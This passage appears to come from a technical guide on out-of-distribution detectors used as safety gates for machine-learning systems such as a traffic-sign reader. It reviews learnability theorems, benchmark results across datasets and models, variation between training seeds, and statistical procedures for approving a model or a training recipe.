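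For detectors built on standard fully connected networks, including those that use the softmax or energy score, learning without overlap is possible only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. The family of detectors would also have to include almost every way of dividing those images, so the theorem has no practical use.

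*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that no amount of ordinary training data guarantees reliable detection, even when a method can choose from an unlimited family of detectors. Any finite set of training inputs is consistent with infinitely many pairs of ordinary and OOD distributions. A detector that accepts the space between the training inputs may miss OOD inputs there, and one that rejects it may raise false alarms on ordinary inputs. For every method, some pair of non-overlapping distributions leads to an expected error of at least α(1 − α), where α is the fraction of inputs that are OOD. If 10% of inputs are OOD, this lower bound is 9%, compared with a 10% error for a detector that accepts everything.

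### What the team has to assume

Learning becomes possible once the team can rule out some distributions. The table summarises what Garov and Chaudhuri prove for ordinary and OOD inputs that do not overlap. The last column matters for planning because a method may be guaranteed to reach its target error even when nobody can say beforehand how much data it will need.

| Further assumption | Can a method reach any target error? | Can the team know the sample size in advance? |
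|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Every OOD input is more than a known distance τ from every ordinary input | Yes | Only if the ordinary inputs fit within a known diameter |
| The density of ordinary inputs, or of OOD inputs, is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Only if the ordinary inputs fit within a known diameter |
| Ordinary inputs occupy a convex region (one without dents or holes) in two or more dimensions | No | No |
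| As in the row above, and ordinary inputs have a density | Yes | No |

The method for the second row accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training input. No OOD input lies that close, so the detector misses none, and its only errors are false alarms where it has no nearby training inputs yet. Filling those gaps can take a lot of data. If ordinary inputs fill a ball of radius 5τ, covering it takes at least 25 balls of radius τ in two dimensions and almost 10 million in ten. Image classifiers often use feature spaces with about a thousand dimensions. The team also has to know τ, which depends on the threat.

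The third row covers some near-OOD inputs, which may lie arbitrarily close to ordinary ones. Fang and colleagues had left open whether near-OOD detection is feasible. It looks promising when the density is smooth, but a team guarding against an unknown sign has no data to check how smooth the density of unknown signs is.

Restricting the shape of the safe region can also be enough to make a detector reliable on shifts it has not seen. In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study learning from accepted examples alone, and note that deciding whether an input is OOD is a problem of this kind. Suppose a landing system is safe whenever its height and speed both lie between fixed but unknown limits, so the safe conditions form a rectangle. The smallest rectangle around the safe training readings lies inside the true one, so a detector that accepts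 only conditions within it never accepts an unsafe one. By a standard calculation, about 1,750 independent readings give 95% confidence that at most 1% of ordinary conditions fall outside the smaller rectangle.

A method can learn the rectangle because overlapping rectangles always intersect in another rectangle. In general, a method can learn the region if and only if the shapes formed by intersecting finitely many allowed regions have a finite VC dimension. Regions on one side of a straight line don't meet this condition, because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides. Ben-David and colleagues add a stricter condition for methods that must output a region of the allowed type.

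The claim in a safety case must therefore be more specific than that a gate catches "anything unusual". A team can claim that the gate rejects every height and speed outside a rectangle, or every input more than τ from the training data, if the team also gives evidence for the assumption. For most image detectors the team has no such evidence, so its claim can only cover the shifts it has tested. Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm".

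The theorems describe worst cases, so they don't predict how a particular detector will handle fog. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data have convenient properties. If so, a detector that does well on a benchmark could do poorly when the data change.

### Seven detectors on 17 reference datasets

De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested whether good results carry over. They used vision-language models, networks trained to match pictures with text. These models can classify a picture without further training by computing how similar the picture is to each class name, and the similarity scores serve as the logits.

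The main experiment tested seven detectors on one model, CLIP, using each of 17 image datasets in turn as the reference data. Most of the 17 shared the same pool of OOD photographs, so the results differ mainly because of the reference data. Four of the detectors score an image by its softmax probability, largest logit, energy and Mahalanobis distance, respectively. The other three are MCM, which scales down the logits before taking the softmax; GL-MCM, which adds evidence from parts of the image; and NegLabel, which also compares the image with thousands of unrelated words.

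The table gives percentage miss rates at a 5% false alarm rate for four of the datasets. The last two columns cover 16 datasets. The researchers left out the seventeenth, a collection of textures, because the OOD pool contained images from it.

| Detector | ImageNet | Bird species | Satellite images | CIFAR-100 | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 68 | 77 | 98 | 87 | 63.7 | 98 |
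| MCM | 61 | 23 | 98 | 83 | 55.8 | 98 |
| GL-MCM | 51 | 47 | 88 | 68 | 52.4 | 96 |
| Largest logit | 75 | 2 | 61 | 65 | 51.3 | 100 |
| Energy | 97 | 21 | 22 | 78 | 68.1 | 100 |
| Mahalanobis | 96 | 2 | 0 | 39 | 34.9 | 96 |
| NegLabel | 47 | 2 | 38 | 89 | 36.5 | 89 |

Each of the seven detectors missed more than 80% of OOD inputs on at least one dataset. The Mahalanobis score had the lowest mean miss rate and missed almost nothing on satellite images, but it missed 96% of OOD images on ImageNet. NegLabel was the best detector on ImageNet but the worst on CIFAR-100, so an ImageNet benchmark would have been a poor guide to choosing a detector for a model that handles small photographs.

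A few of these misses may have been correct decisions, because the researchers did not remove OOD photographs that happened to show a class in the reference data. This can't explain the overall result. ImageNet and CIFAR-100 were paired with standard OOD test sets, and five of the seven detectors (all but GL-MCM and the largest logit) still missed more than 80% of the OOD images on at least one of the two.

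The best detector can also change with the model, as it did in 7 of 13 comparisons in a separate study of three vision-language models and five detectors. With handwritten digits as the reference data, MCM missed 32% of OOD images on CLIP and 89% on another model, SigLIP2.

### Absolute and relative matches

De la Jara and colleagues trace the reversals to two kinds of evidence in the logits. The first, the "level", is the largest logit, which measures how well the image matches its best class in absolute terms. The second, the "sharpness", is the largest logit minus the average logit, which measures how far the best class stands out from the rest. The invented example below gives each model three class names.

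| Image | Similarity to the three class names | Level | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird model, known bird | 0.32, 0.30, 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Bird model, lorry | 0.17, 0.14, 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| General model, known object | 0.28, 0.12, 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| General model, unknown object | 0.28, 0.25, 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

A bird matches the names of all bird species fairly well, while a lorry matches them all badly. No name stands out for either, so only the overall level of the match separates them. In the general model, the known object matches one name much better than the others, while the unknown object matches all three about equally. Their overall levels are the same, so a detector has to use the sharpness of the match to tell them apart.

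MCM discards the level because, like any softmax score, it depends only on the differences between logits. With K classes and a large scaling factor T, the highest probability is approximately

1/K + (largest logit − average logit) / (K · T)

which depends only on the sharpness. Energy does nearly the opposite. On these small logits it follows the average similarity, so it loses most of the information about which class stands out. This explains why MCM failed on satellite images, which match none of the class names sharply even when they are ordinary, and why energy failed on ImageNet.

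NegLabel has a different weakness. It picked almost the same unrelated words from WordNet, a large English dictionary database, for every reference dataset. Compared with MCM, these words lowered the miss rate by 13 points on ImageNet but raised it by 38 points on handwritten digits.

Even the length of the class list affects how the detectors rank. When the researchers gave the model more ImageNet classes, the largest logit fell further behind MCM. Adding new sign types to the sign reader's list could therefore change which detector works best, even if the camera and the roads stay the same.

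### How far a combined score helps

The proposed remedy keeps both kinds of evidence. It computes the original detector's score, the level and the sharpness, and converts each to a percentile among 1,000 ordinary images, where a low percentile means a poor match. The lowest of the three percentiles becomes the image's final score. An image at the 40th, 3rd and 70th percentiles scores 3, so one odd value is enough to raise an alarm. The team sets the alarm threshold on a separate set of ordinary images, which accounts for the extra false alarms that three checks would otherwise cause.

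The combined score lowered the miss rate on five standard tasks with CLIP. The rate fell from 42.6% to 30.5% for MCM, from 68.0% to 32.1% for energy and from 40.0% to 21.7% for Mahalanobis, averaged so that related datasets did not dominate. Replacing the level and the sharpness with random noise raised MCM's miss rate to 54.1%, so the gain came from the information they carried. The choice of detector also mattered less, as the gap between the best and worst of the five detectors that used only class names shrank from 29.9 points to 3.3.

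These averages include some large failures. With MCM as the original score, the combined score still missed 54% of OOD images on ImageNet and 65% on satellite images. The researchers had also developed it on smaller versions of the same five tasks. Across three detectors, nine models and the five tasks, it raised the miss rate in 55 of 135 cases, by as much as 16 points. A milder version, which gives the original score two thirds of the weight, raised the miss rate in only 14 cases, never by more than about 1 point, but lowered it by just 1.5 points on average. The researchers chose that weight after seeing the failures, and they say its results are not independent confirmation.

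### Detectors on models of materials

Gates also have to work for models that do not classify photographs. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict properties of crystals, such as refractive index or stiffness. Researchers use these predictions to decide which new materials to simulate or make, so they deliberately feed the networks unusual inputs. A later section describes a benchmark on recordings of brain activity.

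The benchmark divides materials by fixed chemical or structural rules, so a network might train on materials without nitrogen and then be tested on materials that contain it. Five properties, four network designs and 15 rules gave 264 usable combinations, and the researchers trained the networks three times with different seeds. The best detector, which measures how closely the direction of a material's features matches that of any training material, had an average AUROC of 0.531. Every detector's median AUROC was within 0.01 of 0.5, the value expected from guessing.

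Yu and colleagues tested whether the detectors or the networks' features caused the failures. Like Li, Lu and colleagues, they trained a linear classifier on the features with OOD labels. If even this classifier fails, the features probably lack the information needed to identify OOD inputs. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Property | Classifier with OOD labels | Average detector | Best detector |
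|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.522 | 0.569 |
| Shear modulus | 0.600 | 0.524 | 0.560 |
| Bulk modulus | 0.494 | 0.504 | 0.505 |
| Formation energy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.502 |
| Phonon frequency | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.506 |

For the last three properties, the features caused the poor detection. A more flexible classifier did no better, and the result held for all four network designs. For the first two, Yu and colleagues attribute the poor detection to the detectors, because the classifier beat the average detector by more than their cutoff of 0.05. But it beat the best detector by only 0.03 to 0.04, so the evidence is mixed by that comparison. Results also varied widely around these averages. In some combinations, the classifier separated the materials almost perfectly while the best detector performed close to chance.

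The likely cause is the one that Li, Lu and colleagues found with cats and dogs, which is that a network keeps the information that helps with its task. Bulk modulus depends largely on density and average bond stiffness, so a network can predict it well without recording which elements are present. The classifier stayed near chance on the last three properties even when the chemical make-up of the two groups differed substantially, so the networks had discarded information that was in their inputs. A rule that checked the chemical formula for nitrogen would have found every material containing it, but only a team that already suspected nitrogen would have written that rule.

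The networks' errors were larger on OOD materials than on ordinary ones in only 153 of the 264 combinations, so many of the missed alarms would have prevented nothing. Among those 153, the best detector's AUROC was about 0.18 higher for each doubling of the error ratio. But it averaged only 0.549, so the detector would have been a poor gate even where one was needed.

### Listing the shifts to test

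The choice of test inputs can make a weak detector look strong. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) proposed a more realistic test and found that detectors' performance quickly approached that of random guessing as the images became more realistic. A team should therefore use its hazard analysis to list the shifts that could cause harm, including those with no public dataset.

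Grouping the shifts by cause helps because one detector may handle fog well and stickers badly. For the sign reader, part of the list might look like this.

| Family | Closest to ordinary | Furthest from ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Visibility of 200 metres | Visibility of 25 metres |
| Snow or dirt on the sign | A tenth of the sign hidden | Only the border visible |
| New sign types | A limit of 65 in the usual design | A foreign sign with an unknown shape |
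| Camera faults | Slight loss of focus | A black image |
| Tampering | One small sticker | Stickers that turn a 60 into an 80 |

The list should also include changes the sign reader is supposed to handle, such as rain or a new streetlight. Otherwise, a detector that rejects every change would get a perfect score.

### Holding out whole families

To measure performance on unseen shifts, the team has to leave entire families of shifts out of the design process. Choosing a detector using light fog and testing it on heavy fog only measures how well it extrapolates within fog. The same problem arises when the design and the test use two similar kinds of random noise. The team can hold out each family in turn, choosing the score, its settings and the threshold without that family and then testing on it. The average result estimates how well the design process works for an unforeseen family, provided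 that the shifts met in deployment are no stranger than the families tested.

Each rotation may produce a slightly different gate, so the team also needs to test the final one. It should set aside at least one family until every choice is fixed, then use it only once. De la Jara and colleagues did something similar when they fixed the settings of their combined score before looking at any OOD results from the other two models. The combined score then reduced performance on both ImageNet tasks with SigLIP2, which the researchers would not have learned from CLIP. If a team changes the gate after seeing such a result, it needs a new family for the next final test.

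Related images must also stay on the same side of the split, or the detector may recognise a particular foggy road rather than fog. Dario and colleagues divided their landing images by runway for this reason, and the sign reader's makers should divide theirs by drive and by individual sign.

### Varying the severity

The most severe version of a shift is often the easiest to detect. The invented results below are from the team driving past the same signs in four densities of fog.

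| Visibility | Signs misread | Misreadings that the gate misses | Undetected misreadings per 100 signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 metres | 2% | 90% | 1.8 |
| 100 metres | 6% | 85% | 5.1 |
| 50 metres | 25% | 60% | 15.0 |
| 25 metres | 70% | 3% | 2.1 |

A test in the densest fog alone would give a miss rate of 3%, but the greatest danger is at 50 metres, where the reader already makes many mistakes and the gate still accepts most images because they look ordinary. The team should test more levels around that point to find the density at which the reader's error rate first becomes unacceptable. If the gate starts rejecting images only in denser fog than that, the makers can lower the threshold, or measure visibility directly and exclude fog below a certain visibility from the ODD.

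At each level, the team should also record how many correct readings the gate rejects, because a gate can catch every error by rejecting nearly everything, as the runway monitor did under mild noise.

### Removing contaminated test images

An image labelled OOD may not be OOD. De la Jara and colleagues found the same photograph of an igloo in ImageNet and in Places, a collection that a common benchmark uses as a source of OOD images for ImageNet. A detector that accepts the igloo is right, but the benchmark counts this as a miss. If 50 of 1,000 images labelled OOD show known classes, a detector that catches every truly OOD image and has a 5% false-alarm rate will seem to miss about 5% of the 1,000.

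To see how close the collections in that benchmark are to ImageNet, the researchers measured each image's similarity to its nearest neighbour among 25,000 ImageNet pictures. They set a cutoff that 95% of other ImageNet images passed. Depending on the collection, 93.7% to 99.3% of the supposedly far-OOD images also passed. The label "far-OOD" can therefore cover images that look much like the reference data, though this does not mean that nearly all of them are duplicates.

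The nearest-neighbour search can find candidates for removal, but a person should decide which to remove. Copies of reference images must be removed, as must images that show only a class on the model's list. Unknown signs that closely resemble known ones must stay, because the gate exists to catch them and the test would be easy without them. The team should set the removal rules before it sees the detector's scores, or it may be tempted to discard images the detector missed.

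If the team scores the gate on the model's errors, the result depends less on these labels, but the team still needs correct labels for what each sign shows.

### Reporting the worst family beside the mean

A mean over families depends on which families the team included. On ImageNet with CLIP, MCM missed an average of 61% of OOD images across five sources. It missed 32% of the images from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, and 89% of those from SSB-hard, a set of near-OOD images. Adding three more sources with the same miss rate as iNaturalist would lower the mean to about 50% without any change to the detector.

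The report should give the miss rate for every shift family and severity, and show the worst rate beside the mean. De la Jara and colleagues recommend the same for reference datasets. If the team knows how often a family occurs in use, it can calculate that family's share of the hazard budget. A rare family with a very high miss rate may use less of the budget than common light fog. If nobody knows the frequency, it is safer to base the decision on the worst family. The worst measured rate also depends on chance when each family has few images, as a later section discusses.

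If the results for fog, dirt and camera faults all meet their limits, the safety case can count the gate's benefit for those families, up to the severities tested. For every other shift, the budget should keep the cautious miss rate of 1. The results also apply only to the model, class list and reference data used in the test. De la Jara and colleagues advise retesting whenever the model or the reference data change, and their experiment with longer class lists suggests also retesting when the makers add a sign type.

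## Measuring variation between training runs

A retrained sign reader can be as accurate as the version it replaces but have a much weaker out-of-distribution detector. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) trained the same network on ImageNet five times, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Accuracy stayed between 74.25% and 74.46%. The paper then tested RankFeat, a detector that removes the strongest pattern from the network's features before scoring them. At a 5% false-alarm rate, RankFeat missed 47% of the iNaturalist images on one network and 85% on another.

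A team therefore has to decide whether it is approving one model whose weights will not change or a training recipe that will produce a new model at every update.

### Which variation a frozen model keeps

| Source of variation | One frozen model | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Fixed | New each time |
| Training recipe | Fixed | Changes only if the team changes it |
| Checkpoint (the point in training at which the team saves the weights) | Fixed | Can change unless a written rule picks it |
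| Choice of test classes | Remains, because the unknown signs on the road will differ from those in the test | Remains |
| Calibration sample | Remains, as an error in the threshold | New whenever the team recalibrates |
| Randomness in the score | Remains if the detector draws random numbers | Remains |

An earlier section gave the size of the calibration error, and differences between places of use affect frozen and retrained models alike.

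The last row applies to detectors such as the one in *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026). The detector uses a frozen diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It adds random noise to each input, nudges the noisy image in random directions and measures how the network responds. Over five seeds, with no retraining, its average AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.005. With CIFAR-100 as the reference data, the standard deviation was 0.017. A gate with a random score can flag an image on one run and accept it on the next. The makers can prevent this by fixing the random draws, and they should then test the gate with those draws.

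Published figures for variation between seeds may reflect something other than retraining. In *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), results varied noticeably between seeds because each seed selected different classes as out-of-distribution. A team should check what the seed controlled before using such a figure.

### Small spreads in AUROC, large spreads in misses

The table shows the lowest and highest results among the five networks that Fang, Tao and colleagues trained. Miss rates are measured with each network's threshold set separately to give a 5% false-alarm rate.

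| Detector and OOD images | AUROC | Width | Miss rate | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, textures | 0.803–0.809 | 0.007 | 64–68% | 3 points |
| Energy, iNaturalist | 0.876–0.898 | 0.022 | 53–61% | 8 points |
| RankFeat, textures | 0.904–0.942 | 0.038 | 22–50% | 27 points |
| RankFeat, iNaturalist | 0.786–0.873 | 0.087 | 47–85% | 38 points |
| Mahalanobis, iNaturalist | 0.589–0.691 | 0.102 | 88–93% | 5 points |

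In the first four rows, a small spread in AUROC goes with a much larger spread in misses. A simple model in which ordinary and OOD scores follow bell curves of the same width explains part of this. In that model, if the AUROC rises from 0.90 to 0.94, the miss rate at 5% false alarms falls from 43% to 29%. If the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, the miss rate falls only from 90% to 82%, because a weak detector misses nearly everything at a strict threshold. The Mahalanobis row fits this second case. RankFeat's 27-point spread on textures is about twice what the model predicts, so the shapes of its score distributions probably also changed between runs.

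AUROC and miss rate can rank training runs differently. On textures, RankFeat had a slightly higher AUROC with one network than with another (0.908 against 0.904) but also a higher miss rate (50% against 44%). Reporting the spread of AUROC across seeds therefore does not show that the miss rate is stable.

Which detector performed better also depended on the seed. With the fourth network, RankFeat missed 85% of the iNaturalist images and energy missed 53%. With the fifth, RankFeat missed 47% and energy missed 61%. A team that trained only one network could have had good evidence for either detector, depending on the seed it used.

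Finding a good seed and keeping it does not solve the problem, because a seed that does well on one test set may do badly on another. With the energy score, the fifth network was the worst of the five on iNaturalist and the best on textures. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Jordan in which seeds that did better on one test set did no better, on average, on a second. The 2026 paper itself examines certified robustness, the share of inputs on which a verifier can prove that small changes will not alter the answer. Certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8% over ten seeds, compared with 0.1% for the accuracy of ImageNet networks over 50 seeds. In the 2026 paper, seeds that did well on one test set often did well on another, but the correlation was too uneven to rely on, at 0.96 in one case and 0.46 in another.

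Seed variation can also be as large as the improvements that papers report. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) trained a Mahalanobis-based detector and its classifier with five seeds. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.0013 for accuracy but 0.0085 for average AUROC. The paper's main finding is that AUROC rises from 0.9366 to 0.9483 without CenterLoss, a training term that pulls the features of each class together. Ray measured this gain of 0.0117 with a single seed. If both versions vary as much as the retrained one, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.0085, or 0.012. CenterLoss may well be harmful, but a gap of that size would often appear by chance.

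Averages over several datasets look steadier than the results on each dataset. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested small classifiers that read a language model's internal state to predict whether its answer is wrong. Results varied more between seeds when the test data differed more from the training data. For one method under a large shift, averaging over three datasets cut the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.05. Averaging three independent results that each have a standard deviation of 0.10 would give about 0.06, so the drop doesn't show that the method itself was more stable. A car in fog depends on the gate's miss rate in fog, so the team should report the spread across seeds for each family of shifts.

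### Winning a comparison by luck

*Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2022) measures how often such chance differences determine which detector looks best. It studies a common test in which researchers train a network on some classes of a dataset and use the remaining classes as OOD inputs. Researchers usually repeat this test up to five times with different random splits of the classes and compare the averages.

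Kirchheim and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each of five methods on each dataset of colour images. They then drew five trials per method at random, noted which method had the best average, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. If five trials were enough, the same method would win nearly every time. ODIN usually had the best chance of winning, but OpenMax and temperature scaling, two other methods based on the network's output, also won often on every dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, with one common metric, all five methods won more than 15% of the time, compared with the 20% expected for each if the winner were picked at random.

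Only six pairings of methods showed a statistically significant difference with five or fewer trials, and several others showed none even with 1,000. The methods in those pairings may be equally good, so a team can choose the cheaper one. A team that runs its own comparison should fix the number of trials beforehand, because adding trials until a difference becomes significant makes it more likely that the difference is due to chance.

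These trials changed the classes and the seed together. To separate their effects, Kirchheim and colleagues trained 100 networks on each of five fixed splits of a handwritten-digit dataset. The softmax score's AUROC differed between splits but also varied considerably within each, so a single run is unreliable even when the test classes stay the same.

The sign reader's makers have a fixed list of known signs, so they don't need to average results over different lists. But they choose which unknown signs to test, and a different choice might change the miss rate even for a frozen model.

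### How the training recipe changes the detector

Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 networks that had the same architecture (ResNet-50) and training data (ImageNet) and differed only in their training recipe. The networks included the original ResNet-50, networks trained on altered or adversarial images, networks first trained without labels, and networks trained with recent recipes for high accuracy. The eight OOD sets fell into four categories and ranged from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and artificial images that imitate faults such as a failed sensor.

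The researchers then divided the variation in AUROC among its causes. The category of OOD images explained the most, at 34%, followed by the pairing of network and detector, at 21%. The choice of network or detector alone explained far less than the pairing. A pairing effect means that the best detector depends on the network. For example, suppose detector A scores 0.90 on network 1 and 0.80 on network 2, and detector B does the reverse. Both detectors average 0.85 and so do both networks, so all the variation comes from the pairing.

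A further 9% came from combinations of all three factors, and 11% was unexplained. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD sets, on which all the detectors struggled, the share due to the pairing rose to 33%. The choice of detector therefore looks more important on easy test sets than on hard ones.

Chance differences between seeds probably account for some of the 21%. The study used one network per recipe, so it can't separate the effect of the recipe from the effect of the particular training run. The reversal between RankFeat and energy shows that changing only the seed can change which detector is best.

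More accurate networks were not reliably better at detection. AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to the original network's 76.2% (rank correlation 0.38), but above that level the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). Many of the networks below 76.2% had been trained on adversarial images, which lowers accuracy. The table shows averages over all 21 detectors and eight OOD sets for some of the more accurate networks. FPR95 is an error rate at one strict threshold under either of its two conventions.

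| Training recipe | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.6% | 0.897 | 41% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 0.797 | 59% |
| timm D | 79.95% | 0.835 | 57% |
| timm C2 | 79.97% | 0.834 | 48% |
| timm A1 | 80.14% | 0.847 | 58% |
| timm A1h | 80.15% | 0.757 | 69% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 0.743 | 63% |

The networks trained with timm C2 and timm D, two recipes from a public library of image models, have almost the same accuracy and AUROC, but their FPR95 differs by 10 points. The TorchVision 2 recipe produced the most accurate of the 56 networks, but that network was one of the worst at detection. Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularisation, such as CutMix, which trains on images with pasted-in patches, compresses the features into a smaller space and makes the largest logits more similar, so ordinary and OOD images overlap more.

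Performance fell most for detectors that rely on particular activation patterns. SCALE, which reshapes the activations, had the best average rank, but it and several similar detectors did best or nearly best on the original ResNet-50, the network researchers usually use to develop such methods. GRAM, which compares correlations between features in several layers with those seen in training, was steadier, with an average AUROC on other networks only 1.7 points below its AUROC on the original. For networks with advanced training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, or a separate comparison on the team's own model. They tuned some detectors' settings for each network on a validation set that included OOD images. A team without such images could see larger differences between recipes.

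GRAM is steady, but it is not a good error detector. It separated OOD images from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.90, whether or not the network had classified the ordinary images correctly. Its AUROC for separating the network's mistakes on ordinary images from its correct answers was 0.5003, which is chance level. The softmax score reached 0.85 on that task. Its AUROC for detecting OOD images was 0.91 against correctly classified images and 0.68 against misclassified ones, because it gives high scores to both mistakes and OOD inputs. In the sign reader, GRAM would not help catch a clean 60 sign misread as an 80.

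The study covers one architecture, although a smaller test on vision transformers, a different kind of network, agreed with its main findings.

### Stopping the training at a different point

The same run can also give a better or worse detector depending on when training stops. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, trained text classifiers for up to 20,000 steps, using three seeds, and tested detectors on intermediate checkpoints. The classifiers had converged by 3,000 steps, and their validation loss did not rise afterwards. Detection still got worse with longer training for every combination of score and classifier except the Mahalanobis score on one of the three classifiers.

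FPR95 worsened more than AUROC. In this paper, FPR95 is the share of ordinary texts that raise an alarm when the detector catches 95% of OOD texts, so longer training led to more false alarms. Colombo and colleagues recommend stopping early. A team that picks the checkpoint only by validation loss would not notice the decline, so it should also test detection when choosing a checkpoint, using shifts other than those held out for the final test.

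### Approving a training recipe

To approve a recipe, the team needs evidence about models it has not trained yet. A common approach is to train five models and quote the worst result. Let q be the miss rate that 95% of all possible runs stay below. The worst of n runs fails to reach q only if all n runs fall below it, which has a probability of 0.95ⁿ. The confidence that the worst run bounds at least 95% of future runs is therefore

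1 − 0.95ⁿ

With five runs, that is 23%. The calculation does not depend on how miss rates are distributed, but the runs must be independent and typical of future ones.

| Training runs | Confidence that the worst bounds 95% of future runs | Share of future runs that the worst bounds with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 55% |
| 10 | 40% | 74% |
| 20 | 64% | 86% |
| 29 | 77% | 90% |
| 59 | 95% | 95% |

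Assuming that results follow a bell curve reduces the number of runs needed but can give a useless bound. Under that assumption, the bound from five runs at 95% confidence is the average plus 4.2 standard deviations. For energy on iNaturalist, this gives 55.3 + 4.2 × 3.4, or about 70%. For RankFeat it gives 122%, which is useless because the true value can't exceed 100%. Five runs are also too few to check whether the results follow a bell curve.

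The procedure for a recipe could be as follows:

1. Write down everything that will stay the same at each update, including the training data or the rule for collecting it, the code, the rule for choosing a checkpoint, the detector and the calibration method.
2. Decide that a run passes only if it meets every limit on misses and false alarms in every family of shifts.
3. Train 59 models with different seeds. If future updates will use new calibration data, draw a new calibration set for each model too.
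4. Approve the recipe if all 59 pass. A team that wants to allow one failure needs 93 runs and has to decide this before it sees any results.

The team can't leave out a run because its detector turned out badly, unless the training recipe includes a check that would also reject such a run in future. Accuracy won't work as that check, because the networks on which RankFeat was best and worst at detecting iNaturalist images had nearly the same accuracy, 74.33% and 74.29%.

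Even after 59 passes, one future model in 20 could still fail, so each new model needs its own test. If the team will test every model fully anyway, it can approve the recipe after far fewer runs. With 14 passes out of 14, it can be 95% confident that at least 80% of future runs will pass, which would mean an average of at most 1.25 training runs for each model that passes. The stricter 59-run standard makes sense mainly when updates are too frequent for full tests, or when each customer's system trains its own model.

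### Approving one model

A team that trains a single model can ignore variation between seeds, because it tests the weights that it will install. If it trains several models and keeps the best, that model's measured result will look too good, because the choice partly reflects lucky measurement error. Suppose five models all truly miss 10% of harmful failures, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of the five will appear to miss about 7.7% on average.

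The team should therefore choose the model on development data, freeze its weights, class list, image processing, detector and threshold, and then test the complete system on the held-out families. The approval should identify the exact files, for example by a cryptographic checksum, so that nobody can later install a different checkpoint under the same name.

Approving a single model needs only one training run, while strict approval of a training recipe needs 59, but the evidence then covers only that model. For a gate whose makers update it a few times a year, approving each model is usually the better choice.

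### Ensembles as a remedy

A team can combine training runs instead of choosing among them. Fang, Tao and colleagues averaged the logits or features of several independently trained networks and computed the OOD score from the average. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the miss rate, in percent, at 5% false alarms.

| Detector and OOD images | One network | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
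| Softmax, iNaturalist | 58.4 ± 1.9 | 54.7 ± 1.0 | 53.4 ± 0.5 |
| Energy, iNaturalist | 55.3 ± 3.4 | 51.3 ± 1.8 | 49.2 ± 1.0 |
| RankFeat, iNaturalist | 63.1 ± 14.0 | 49.2 ± 13.0 | 40.9 ± 5.4 |
| Mahalanobis, textures | 53.5 ± 8.2 | 44.6 ± 8.9 | 39.0 ± 7.6 |
| Mahalanobis, Places | 83.9 ± 1.8 | 83.4 ± 2.8 | 84.1 ± 3.6 |

The lower averages are good evidence for ensembles. Four networks with RankFeat missed 41%, fewer than the best single network's 47%. The smaller standard deviations are weaker evidence, because the researchers drew every ensemble from the same five networks, so any two different groups of four share three members. Averaging the separate miss rates of four of the five networks would reduce the standard deviation from 14 to about 3 without improving any detector. Ensembles of newly trained networks would probably vary more than the last column shows.

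The benefit also depends on the score. The Mahalanobis score improved on textures but not on Places, where its spread grew. The ensemble's members have to come from separate training runs, since combining slightly altered copies of one network helped much less. Part of the gain might come from the ensemble's larger size, so Fang, Tao and colleagues also compared three small networks with one larger network with slightly more parameters than the three combined. With the energy score, the three small networks together missed 50% of the iNaturalist images, and the larger network missed 57%. With GradNorm, a score based on gradients, the larger network generally did better.

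An ensemble of four needs about four times as much computation per image, so it may not finish in time to slow the car. It also can't provide information that none of its members learned.

For approval, the ensemble counts as one model, so replacing one member creates a new ensemble that the team has to test again. Approving a recipe for ensembles of four takes 59 independent ensembles, or 236 training runs.

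### What to retest after an update

How much the team has to repeat depends on what has changed.

| Change | What can shift | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New calibration data, same model | The threshold | Misses and false alarms at the new threshold, using the stored test scores |
| New software or processor, same weights | Rounding, and with it some scores | A fixed set of inputs, to compare old and new scores; all tests if any decisions change |
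| Retraining with the same recipe, or a different checkpoint | The features, the scores and which inputs the model gets wrong | Fitting the detector, setting the threshold and testing every family |
| New recipe | Also which detector works best | The comparison of detectors, then everything in the row above |
| New sign type on the list | Also which inputs count as unknown | The choice of test signs, then everything in the retraining row |

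The team shouldn't reuse the old threshold for a retrained model. The usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same if every logit rises by 2, but that same shift lowers the energy score by 2 for every input. With the old threshold, the gate would raise fewer alarms and miss more out-of-distribution inputs, while the model's answers and accuracy stayed the same. Most published comparisons set a new threshold for each network, so they don't show this problem.

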